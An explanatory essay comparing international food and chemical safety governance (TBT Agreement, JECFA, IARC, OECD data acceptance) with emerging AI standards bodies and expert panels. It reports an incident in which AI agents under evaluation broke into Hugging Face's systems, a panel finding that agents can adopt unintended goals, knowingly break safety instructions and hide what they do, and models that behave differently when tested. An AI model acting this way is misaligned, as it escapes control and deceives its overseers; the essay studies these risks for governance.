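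Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows an international standard and pursues one of the objectives listed in the treaty is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

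This duty is looser than the one in the SPS Agreement. Legitimate objectives include national security and preventing deception as well as health, and the list is not exhaustive. A government that departs from the standard does not automatically need a risk assessment. In a 2002 dispute over which fish could be sold as sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the complaining country must show that the international standard would achieve the regulator's aims. Peru showed this, and the EU lost.

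Suppose a country required home-care robots to understand elderly people equally well whatever their accent, and rejected robots that met a looser international standard on bias. Under the TBT Agreement, the country could argue that the standard does not achieve the country's aim of equal treatment. That aim would be acceptable, whereas in Codex it would have counted as one of the "other factors".

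The bigger problem is that the TBT Agreement applies only to goods. It could cover an AI model inside a robot, a car or a hospital scanner, but most people use frontier models through websites, apps and APIs, which look more like services. The WTO's agreement on services has no equivalent duty to base rules on international standards. A country could therefore face a TBT complaint for restricting a scanner because of the model inside it, but probably not for blocking a website that offers the same model.

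da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, reports that WTO members have not agreed whether existing treaties apply to digital products. In practice, some have notified the TBT Committee of their draft AI rules and questioned one another's. The committee can thus expose a disagreement early, even if nobody could win a case about it.

The treaty also doesn't name a body to set AI standards, whereas the SPS Agreement names Codex for food. In 2000 the TBT Committee listed principles for making international standards, including transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus. An agreement among a few governments or companies would probably not qualify as an international standard.

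### The AI standards that exist

The main formal body is SC 42, a joint committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017. By August 2024 it had published 31 AI standards and was working on 36 more. Some define terms, while ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how a company should organise its management of AI, and auditors can certify that a company follows it. Anthropic is among its users.

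None of these standards specifies which abilities make a frontier model too dangerous to release. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares ISO's risk management standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies' frameworks contain capability thresholds and tests for particular dangers, but often do not define risk or explain why a threshold is where it is. ISO's standards are more systematic about both, but they are abstract and were designed before general-purpose models. ISO reviews its standards only every five years. The general ISO standards do not explicitly cover incident reporting, but some of the companies' frameworks do.

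European standards have more legal force. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the EU's AI Act, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law, much as a country is when it follows Codex. The two bodies have adopted some ISO/IEC texts but found others inadequate for the Act. Their standards for the Act mainly cover high-risk uses such as hiring. For the most capable models, the EU relies for now on its Code of Practice, which is not a formal standard.

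### Should formal bodies set standards for the frontier?

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi argue that we should not. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and focused on fairness in large language models. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, and its writers have to reach consensus. If a committee had started writing a standard test of hacking ability in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it would have finished between November 2026 and May 2028, after Mythos appeared in April 2026.

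Interviewees also doubted that technical committees can settle questions of value. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", which treats a selection process as possibly discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to apply in Britain. Others described unequal participation. Some large technology companies paid people to work on standards full-time and placed experts on several national committees, while OpenAI was largely absent. Each country has one vote, so a company with staff on several committees can influence several votes.

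Roberts and Ziosi want formal bodies to standardise "trailing-edge" issues, meaning well-established ones, mainly through rules about how organisations manage risk. Industry groups and government AI security institutes would write the detailed technical tests. They reject faster procedures at ISO because these could weaken scrutiny and let companies capture the process. They also reject replacing ISO altogether, as happened with internet standards. Companies needed common internet standards for their products to work together, but they have less reason to agree on rules that mainly protect other people.

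Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for "ISO-like" protocols under which every AI system would carry a machine-readable label with its purpose, limitations, data sources, energy use and measures of bias. Each government would apply its own thresholds to the same information. They expect the label to spread because buyers will require it, as lists of software components did when the US government began to require them from its suppliers.

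Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 400 in each group are qualified. A hiring model shortlists 300 men and 250 women, all of them qualified. The women's shortlisting rate is 83 percent of the men's, so the model passes the four-fifths rule. But it shortlisted 75 percent of the qualified men and only 62.5 percent of the qualified women, so a country that requires equal chances for equally qualified people would reject it. A label reporting both measures would let regulators using either test judge the model without having to agree about fairness.

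But Wasi and colleagues require only one overall measure and one that compares groups, and they let the developer choose both, so a developer could publish whichever results look best and omit the rest. They accept that cryptographic signatures prove only that nobody has altered a number, so outside auditors would have to repeat the tests. The three kinds of measurement they develop in detail are the wrong ones for frontier risks. Their label has space for threat models and known vulnerabilities, but no agreed measure of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

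The two proposals are more compatible than they look. Both let governments decide what risk is acceptable, and a reporting format can stay the same while the tests behind it change. Wasi and colleagues suggest updating the label's core every few years and adding modules in between.

Limiting formal standards to established issues is not enough, because governments must also agree about what a standard is for. Zilpaterol was a thoroughly established issue and nobody was contesting JECFA's assessment, but the Codex vote still split 88 to 49. Fairness in hiring is an older problem than AI-assisted weapons, yet governments are much closer to agreement about weapons, where the main obstacles to a standard are speed and secrecy. Disagreement over fairness is about values, and more years of research would not remove it.

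When an international standards body delegates technical work to others, the TBT Committee's principles still apply to that work, according to da Fonseca Azevedo. Five companies or three governments could write a test quickly and expertly, but for it to count as part of an international standard, they would need the openness and consensus that make ISO slow. A test that stayed outside the formal system would have no special weight in trade law. Rival governments might therefore find it easier to use, since adopting it wouldn't give anyone a legal argument against their own rules.

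## Shared science bodies

Governments that vote against one another in Codex still take advice from the same scientists. JECFA, the joint FAO and WHO committee that recommended the ractopamine limits, has assessed food additives since 1956 and now also covers contaminants and veterinary drugs. FAO and WHO choose its members from scientists who answer a public call. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, and WHO's rules entitle any member to add a dissenting opinion to the report.

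A shared science body lets countries with different levels of protection start from the same estimate of the danger. But that estimate includes some decisions about how careful to be. Two expert bodies can also study the same substance and appear to contradict each other.

### From a rat study to a daily limit

Toxicologists feed groups of animals different doses of an additive, often for most of the animals' lives, and compare them with a group that gets none. Suppose four groups of rats receive 0, 100, 400 and 1,600 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and only the last group develops kidney damage. JECFA would take 400 as the "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which the researchers saw no harm.

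JECFA would then usually divide by a safety factor of 100, which allows for people being ten times as sensitive as rats and for some people being ten times as sensitive as others. The result, 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. For a 60-kilogram adult, that is 240 milligrams a day. JECFA also estimates how much of the additive people eat and compares that with the acceptable daily intake.

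Several of these steps require judgment as well as measurement. Toxicologists have to decide which changes in an animal count as harm, since an enlarged liver may be damaged or may just be coping with extra work. The "no effect" dose also depends on the size of the experiment. If a dose harms 5 percent of rats, a group of 10 will show no harm 60 percent of the time, but a group of 50 only 8 percent of the time. Small studies therefore tend to produce higher, less protective limits. Many assessors now fit a curve to all the data and start from the dose that would cause a small effect, which someone still has to choose.

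Two American government scientists proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. Later research suggests that it protects most people from most substances, but no experiment could show that 100 is correct and 50 is not, because the answer depends on how much remaining risk is tolerable. Deciding what counts as "appreciable" requires the same judgement. So does choosing whose diet to compare with the limit, since a committee that looks at average consumers may miss a problem for those who eat the most.

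The method also assumes that a safe dose exists. JECFA generally declines to set a daily intake for an additive that causes cancer by damaging DNA directly. It did set one for the hormone oestradiol in 1999, though the EU's scientists disagreed.

### Aspartame in July 2023

In 1981 JECFA set its first limit for the sweetener aspartame at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, a hundredth of the dose that rats had tolerated. On 14 July 2023 the committee announced that it saw no reason to change the limit. The same day IARC, the WHO cancer agency whose monographs the EU had cited unsuccessfully in defence of its beef ban, classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans".

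A person weighing 70 kilograms can consume 2,800 milligrams of aspartame a day under JECFA's limit. A can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 milligrams, so this person would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food. A child weighing 20 kilograms would reach it at about three or four cans.

IARC classifies substances by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer at some dose, and does not estimate how many people they will harm. Its categories are carcinogenic, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic and not classifiable. Processed meat and tobacco smoke are both in the top group because the evidence for each is convincing. But WHO has cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco.

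For aspartame, IARC's experts relied mainly on three studies that linked artificially sweetened drinks to liver cancer. They considered this evidence limited because they could not rule out chance or other explanations. For example, overweight or diabetic people have a higher risk of liver cancer and may be more likely to choose diet drinks. JECFA reviewed much of the same research within weeks and found the link unconvincing. It also noted that the gut breaks aspartame down into substances also found in ordinary foods.

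The two findings are compatible because IARC assessed a hazard and JECFA assessed a risk. WHO published them together, so readers saw the hazard label beside the limit. The US Food and Drug Administration still objected publicly to IARC's label and kept its own limit of 50 milligrams per kilogram, 25% higher than JECFA's.

### Glyphosate: different questions and different evidence

The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate is harder to resolve this way. In March 2015 IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic". That November EFSA, the EU's food risk assessor, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. In 2016 the joint FAO and WHO meeting on pesticide residues, JECFA's counterpart for pesticides, found that it was unlikely to cause cancer through the diet.

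The FAO and WHO experts had asked a different question from IARC. They considered traces of glyphosate in food, whereas IARC's evidence on humans came mostly from people who worked with weedkillers and may have had far more contact with them. Glyphosate could therefore be dangerous to farm workers but harmless to people who eat traces of it.

However, EFSA's conclusion was about hazard, like IARC's. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency, which classifies chemicals by hazard alone, also found no grounds to label glyphosate a carcinogen. The disagreement between IARC and the European agencies therefore came from the evidence and how they read it.

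IARC considers only publicly available research, while the European assessors also had unpublished studies from manufacturers. IARC also considered tests on commercial weedkillers, which contain chemicals besides glyphosate, but the Europeans were assessing glyphosate itself. The two sides also interpreted some of the same animal experiments differently.

In a 1983 study, researchers fed glyphosate to male mice and eventually counted kidney tumours in one of 49 untreated mice, none of 49 on a low dose, one of 50 on a middle dose and three of 50 on the highest dose. A test for a rising trend across all four groups gives about a 3 percent probability that chance alone would produce such a pattern. Comparing only the highest-dose group with the untreated mice gives a probability of about 32 percent. IARC gave weight to the trend. The European assessors pointed out that such tumours also occur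 in untreated mice and that the highest dose was extreme, equivalent to about 340 grams a day for a 70-kilogram adult.

Later research has not settled the matter. A 2018 study of more than 54,000 American pesticide applicators found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that most concerned IARC. A 2019 analysis that pooled this study with others estimated that the most exposed people had a 41 percent higher risk, with a plausible range of 13 to 75 percent.

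Even experts who agreed that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer set different limits on daily intake. The FAO and WHO experts allowed 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight and EFSA allowed 0.5. Both used a safety factor of 100 but started from different animal studies.

In California, a hazard finding has legal consequences by itself. Under state law, IARC's classification led officials to add glyphosate to a list of carcinogens, although federal courts blocked the warning labels that would have followed. In Europe, member states remained divided after the scientists gave their answer. They failed to reach the required majority for or against renewing glyphosate's approval in 2023, so the Commission renewed it until 2033. The dispute did lead to one useful reform, a 2019 EU law that requires EFSA to publish the safety studies companies submit. Outsiders can now check much of the evidence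 that only regulators used to see.

### Governments' control over the text

JECFA and IARC publish their findings without asking governments to approve them. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, but member governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

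Governments approve each IPCC summary line by line, with scientists present to object to wording that the full report does not support. In 2014, governments removed charts of emissions by country income group from one summary, though the charts stayed in the full report. Governments can therefore keep an unwelcome fact out of the pages that ministers read, but they cannot easily disown the sentences they have accepted. Each report cycle takes six to seven years, and the Council on Foreign Relations finds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

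The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, relies on three panels that cover the ozone layer, environmental effects, and technology and economics. They report at least every four years. Governments set many of the questions but do not negotiate the panels' findings. The technology committees include many people from industry, who know whether a substitute for a banned chemical will work.

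In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China, and global emissions then fell. The scientists could do this without any government's cooperation because they could measure the gas from another country.

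The newest of these bodies is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution, which governments founded in Uruguay in June 2025. Its member governments decide what it works on, as in the IPCC, and it may inform policy but not prescribe it. Negotiators took more than three years to create it after the UN Environment Assembly asked for one in March 2022.

### The International AI Safety Report

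AI has two comparable bodies. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides the staff. Some 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers control the text and do not recommend policies. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) summarises the procedures, under which the writers should explain where and why experts disagree and can note any dissenting views that remain.

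The second edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries worked on it, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, and it informed discussions at that month's summit in New Delhi. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed.

### The UN panel

The second body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created without a vote in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve. The panel assesses existing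 research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but it may not prescribe policy or assess military AI.

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's competence. The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay cast the other vote against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported. Two Americans and two Chinese experts sit on the panel.

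Developing countries had wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, according to Tony Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN. Almost everyone wanted to keep out the influence of large technology companies, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

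The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a middle course, in which an advisory council could amend the text if two-thirds of its members agreed to each change, and the report would carry notes of dissent. One country could not have blocked a sentence, as it can under consensus rules, but two-thirds of the council could have rewritten findings that the scientists stood by.

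| Body | Who chooses the experts | What it concludes | Governments' control of the text | How disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JECFA | FAO and WHO | Daily intakes and residue limits for single substances | None | Members can add dissenting opinions |
| IARC | IARC | Whether something can cause cancer | None | Majority vote if consensus fails |
| IPCC | Scientists whom governments elect, mostly from governments' nominees | Ranges, with levels of confidence | Line-by-line approval of summaries | Confidence ratings and recorded objections |
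| Montreal Protocol panels | Governments and panel chairs | State of the ozone layer, feasibility of substitutes | Governments set questions only | Minority views in reports |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair, with advisers from governments | State of the evidence on AI risks | Comments on drafts | Writers can note dissent |
| UN AI panel | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | State of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | None | A statement of "broad consensus" |

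The UN panel is weakest at showing where its members disagree. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that no member is expected to endorse every point, so a reader cannot tell whether 39 members accepted a given sentence or only 25. Britain had asked the members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the rules. The resolution that created the panel contains no such rules because governments could not agree on them.

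### What the UN panel found in 2026

The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report describes how developers control most of the evidence about their own models, and how some models can recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. It also covers subjects that the AI Safety Report treats as secondary or leaves out, such as languages that AI handles poorly. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

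On weapons, the two AI bodies differ much as IARC and JECFA do, with one describing a hazard and the other a risk. According to Just Security's account of the AI Safety Report, current systems can already help people without expertise design dangerous biological agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI agrees that AI is lowering the expertise such work requires, but finds the extent of the risk poorly understood. Bengio signed both statements, as chair of one body and co-chair of the other.

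Critics focused on the panel's choices rather than its facts. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the panel for not explaining how it chose and ranked its topics, which leaves readers unable to tell whether a topic is prominent because it matters most or because it suits the members' specialisms. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" because it leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio notes that the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. A government that thinks of AI as a thing that acts may regulate the AI's behaviour and overlook the company behind it.

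Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes calls for adaptive rules, a narrower digital divide and a move from abstract ethics to implementation. It mentions no commitments, and the Dialogue has no power to impose any. The organisers of the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, are supposed to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in the session that begins later that year.

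On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's finding that an agent had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

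The panel gives two explanations for the incident. The more immediate one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't take uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable. A government that expects the worst and one that blames poor security could both accept this account.

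### What a shared body can settle

An expert body can establish that an event happened, that a model has a certain ability, or that an estimate lies within a certain range. Such findings limit what governments can credibly argue. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, a government would struggle to claim that AI agents break out of their restrictions only in laboratories.

Governments can use the same range of estimates to support opposite policies. The results of the 2025 trial with laboratory beginners, for example, were consistent with AI either hindering them or more than doubling their chances of success. An expert body could confirm that range and explain which further trials would narrow it. But governments could cite the upper end to justify restricting the models or the lower end to justify waiting. The body cannot choose between these policies without judging how harmful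 each mistake would be, which is a question about acceptable risk.

No shared body has yet assessed the safety of an AI model the way JECFA assesses a food additive. Both AI bodies summarise others' research, and neither tests models, though several government institutes do. JECFA also has a method for turning a dossier on one substance into a number that Codex can write into a standard. AI assessors have no agreed equivalent of the acceptable daily intake and no agreed dose to measure, since the danger of a model depends on its tools, safeguards and users.

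AI expert bodies also rely on developers for evidence. JECFA depends on manufacturers too, but chemists elsewhere can buy aspartame and repeat an experiment, just as they can sample the air for CFCs. Outsiders can test a released AI model through its public interface, but usually not the version without safeguards, and they can't test an unreleased model at all. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. An expert body could therefore agree unanimously on a finding that only reflected which evidence the companies had selected. A partial remedy, suggested by Europe's reform after glyphosate, is to require companies to publish the safety studies they submit, except for details that would help an attacker.

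### Keeping up with new models

JECFA could keep the same aspartame limit for 42 years because the molecule did not change. AI systems change faster. Anthropic announced Mythos two months after the second AI Safety Report was published. The UN panel's next annual report is due ten months after its first, in time for the May 2027 Dialogue.

The panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks will be about three to six times as long when the next report appears. Measurements of particular models' abilities will be out of date by then, but the conclusion that developers control most of the evidence will probably still hold, because it depends on laws and contracts rather than on the models.

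Thematic briefs are quicker to produce than annual reports. The panel published an unedited advance version of its Hugging Face brief the same summer as the incident. But briefs get less scientific scrutiny, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and readers may not notice the difference. The panel spent three months and more than 60 online meetings on its first report, and even that was preliminary.

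An AI body could also borrow JECFA's safety factor to allow for progress between assessments. Suppose governments decided that a model needs extra safeguards once it can carry out hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. If the next assessment is ten months away and abilities double every four months, the body would have to flag any model that can do tasks of about 7 hours. If they double every seven months, the threshold would be about 15 hours. Either figure is consistent with the evidence, so governments would have to decide in advance how cautious the experts should be, as Codex is meant to do for JECFA.

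## Accepting each other's test results

Expert committees such as JECFA rarely run experiments and mostly assess studies that laboratories have done for manufacturers. If every government required a study by its own laboratories, a company selling a weedkiller in ten countries might have to run the same rat study ten times. Since 1981 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, have avoided much of this repetition through mutual acceptance of data. Each country must accept safety tests from the others if the laboratory followed agreed methods, but it draws its own conclusions from them.

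### From one country's laboratory to another's regulator

Suppose an Indian laboratory is testing whether a new weedkiller causes cancer, and the manufacturer wants to sell it in Germany and the United States. The laboratory starts from an OECD test guideline, a detailed method that governments have agreed on. More than 150 are in force, according to the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety*. The guideline for cancer studies in rodents asks for at least 50 males and 50 females at each of three or more doses, plus an untreated group, and a study in rats normally lasts two years. The German and American regulators don't have to argue about how many animals are enough.

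The laboratory must also follow the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, which govern how it runs a study and keeps records. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* lists what the principles cover, including the layout of storage areas, the calibration of equipment, the handling of animals and the archiving of results. One scientist is responsible for the whole study, and colleagues who do not work on it check that the staff follow the written plan. If a technician finds a dead rat, the records should show who found it, when, and what happened to its tissues.

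Indian government inspectors then check the laboratory, and inspectors from OECD countries check the Indian inspectors. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* describes how a visiting team evaluates each national inspection programme every ten years and a working party of governments agrees on the final report. So Germany doesn't need to send anyone to the laboratory, and if it has good reason to doubt a particular laboratory, it can ask the Indian authorities about it.

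After these checks, Germany and the United States must accept the study. The OECD explains that the 1981 decision requires countries to accept one another's data for assessing risks to health and the environment, but only recommends that they use the same guidelines and laboratory principles in their own testing. If a country rejects a company's study, the company can report this to the OECD's staff.

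### One dossier, two decisions

A regulator that must accept a study can still draw its own conclusions from it. Suppose the rats show no harm at 10 milligrams of the weedkiller per kilogram of body weight a day, and field tests show that wells near treated farms will contain about 1 microgram per litre. The first regulator divides the rats' dose by the usual safety factor of 100, which allows a 60-kilogram adult 6 milligrams a day. It reserves a tenth of that for drinking water and assumes that people drink two litres a day, so its limit is 300 micrograms per litre. The expected level in the wells is 300 times lower than the limit, so the regulator approves the weedkiller.

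The second regulator accepts every number in the dossier, but its law allows no more than 0.1 micrograms of any pesticide per litre of groundwater, however harmless the pesticide. The wells contain ten times that much, so it refuses approval. Europe and the United States reached opposite decisions on the weedkiller atrazine for much the same reason. The EU applies a limit of 0.1 micrograms to almost all pesticides, and in 2004 it withdrew approval for atrazine because the evidence did not show that groundwater would stay below that limit. American farmers still use atrazine, and regulators there set the drinking water limit at 3 micrograms per litre, based on its toxicity.

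Mutual acceptance of data handles this kind of disagreement well, because governments only have to agree on how to measure. It is less useful when they disagree about which harms count. If no guideline exists for a harm, no country has to accept another country's data on it. A regulator who cares about that harm can still ask the company for a separate study, but the company then loses the benefit of the common system.

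### Who belongs, and what it saves

All 38 OECD members take part, along with Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. A country outside the OECD joins in two stages. As a provisional member, it has to accept other members' data, but they don't have to accept its data until OECD evaluators approve its inspection programme. Argentina's full membership covers only some types of product. China is not a member, although the OECD says the growth of chemical industries such as China's is reducing OECD countries' share of world production. Still, countries as different as India and the United States qualify on the same terms, without having to share a view of risk.

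In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemical safety work saved EUR 309 million a year after costs. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows how the 2019 figure was calculated. About two-thirds of the gross saving comes from new pesticides. Companies introduce 11 a year, each costs EUR 21.5 million to test, and each goes on sale in an average of 3.5 world regions. The OECD assumed that without common methods, each region after the first would reject 35 percent of the data, so companies would have to repeat those tests:

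2.5 × 0.35 × 11 × EUR 21.5 million ≈ EUR 207 million

Similar calculations for disinfectants and industrial chemicals, using rejection rates of 35 and 30 percent, account for nearly all the rest. The OECD compared the total of EUR 318 million with EUR 8 million in costs for staff, travel and meetings. It also estimated that the work spares nearly 33,000 laboratory animals a year from tests of new industrial chemicals alone, partly because companies can sometimes predict a chemical's effects by computer.

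The estimate depends most on the rejection rates, which come from a survey of the companies that benefit. If regions would have rejected half as much pesticide data, the saving on pesticides would also halve, to about EUR 103 million. The OECD considers its assumption conservative because it doubts countries would accept 65 percent of data from unfamiliar methods. But the true saving would be smaller if companies would otherwise have run one study to the strictest country's method and used it everywhere. The estimate also leaves out sales that companies would have lost while repeating tests, which could be worth about as much as the tests. Nearly half of the growth since the previous estimate, EUR 177 million in 2010, comes from counting disinfectants and similar products for the first time.

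### False records, old methods and missing studies

American regulators introduced good laboratory practice after discovering in 1976 that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing firms, had been fabricating results. A jury convicted three of its former managers in 1983. Good laboratory practice makes fraud harder but does not prevent it. In 2019 an undercover activist filmed inside LPT, a certified German laboratory, and former employees alleged that staff had altered results. Campaigners then found LPT studies in the EU's dossier on glyphosate.

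A false study now does more damage than it did before 1981, because 45 countries may have to accept it. Governments designed the system to prevent repeat studies, but repeating a study is one of the best ways to detect a fabricated one.

The test methods also go out of date. The OECD adopted its guideline for rodent cancer studies in 1981 and did not revise it until 2009. It approved a less lethal alternative to the traditional poisoning test in 1992 but kept the old test for another ten years. The OECD does update its guidelines regularly. *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) lists a new animal-free test of whether a chemical stimulates the enzymes that break down drugs. But governments have to agree on each change, and the OECD expects consensus to take longer as the science gets harder and more countries take part.

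The third weakness is that a company's study can count for more than a better academic one. Academic laboratories often use new methods that no guideline covers, and few can afford the inspections and archives that good laboratory practice requires, so regulators may consider their studies but don't have to accept them.

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration relied mainly on two large industry-funded studies when it drafted its assessment of bisphenol A, or BPA, a chemical used in plastics and the lining of food cans. Both followed good laboratory practice and found no harm at low doses, although many academic studies had found harm. Supporters of the agency's approach could answer that the academic studies were often small and hard to reproduce. In 2023 the EU's food risk assessor, EFSA, made its daily limit 20,000 times lower, based on academic research into immune cells in mice.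 Germany's risk assessors considered the new limit far too strict. The EU banned BPA from food packaging in 2024, while American rules still allowed it. Good laboratory practice affected which evidence each side trusted most, though it did not cause the whole disagreement.

### The AI institutes' network

Government AI institutes have begun to work on common test methods through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations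 driven forward*.

Countries with different attitudes to risk can cooperate most easily on measurement, as chemical regulators have done. Dropping "safety" from the network's name can still look like a retreat, and it came ten months after Britain dropped the word from its own institute's name. The more important difference from the OECD system is that network members have no duty to accept one another's results.

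*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in February 2026, sets out the principles on which members agreed, most of which chemical regulators would recognise. Testers should decide in advance what they want to find out, publish enough for others to repeat the test, read transcripts of what the model did, report uncertainty, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

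Members had not settled the harder questions of how much information evaluators should share, which tests to prioritise, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them. They also disagreed about whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Without one, a test measures at most a hazard. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), called the consensus "preliminary" and promised that the American institute would keep advocating US interests.

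The network's first detailed guidance followed in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for independent testers and covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It leaves out tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Most of the evidence about AI-assisted weapons and loss of control comes from these kinds of tests. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, which would suit a system of mutual acceptance in which each country interprets them for itself.

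### What the joint tests taught

The institutes have also tested models together. In the first exercise, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, command of several languages, and whether it invented facts about a text it was given. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the same model's results.

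For the second exercise, published in 2025, testers translated thousands of prompts and used them to test two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, copyright, and attempts to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. The safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against the tricks. The testers also found that AI graders still needed human checks. An institute that tested only in English would have missed some of these weaknesses, and Kenya's government would have good reason not to rely on its results.

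The third exercise, in 2025, concerned AI agents. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, and the subjects included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public tests, mainly to learn how to test agents rather than to judge the models. Testing agents is difficult partly because a simple score does not distinguish an agent that refuses to commit fraud from one that tries and fails. The exercises are evidence that common methods are needed, but they have not yet produced them.

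### Good laboratory practice for AI

A counterpart to good laboratory practice would have to record how hard the testers tried to get a model to show what it can do (elicitation), for example by rewriting the instructions or giving it more time to reason. Honest testers can report different results for the same model depending on how many attempts they allow. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10 percent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually report failure, while a tester who allows ten and counts any success will report success about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

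Toxicologists have a related problem, because almost anything looks safe at a low enough dose. Under their cancer guideline, the top dose should therefore be high enough to cause some toxicity. An AI guideline could similarly set a minimum effort, such as a number of attempts, a computing budget and hours of work by skilled testers. Under the guidance, testers should record every setting they try, but they have no such minimum to meet. Records alone would not be enough, because a developer who pays for a test benefits if the testers give up early.

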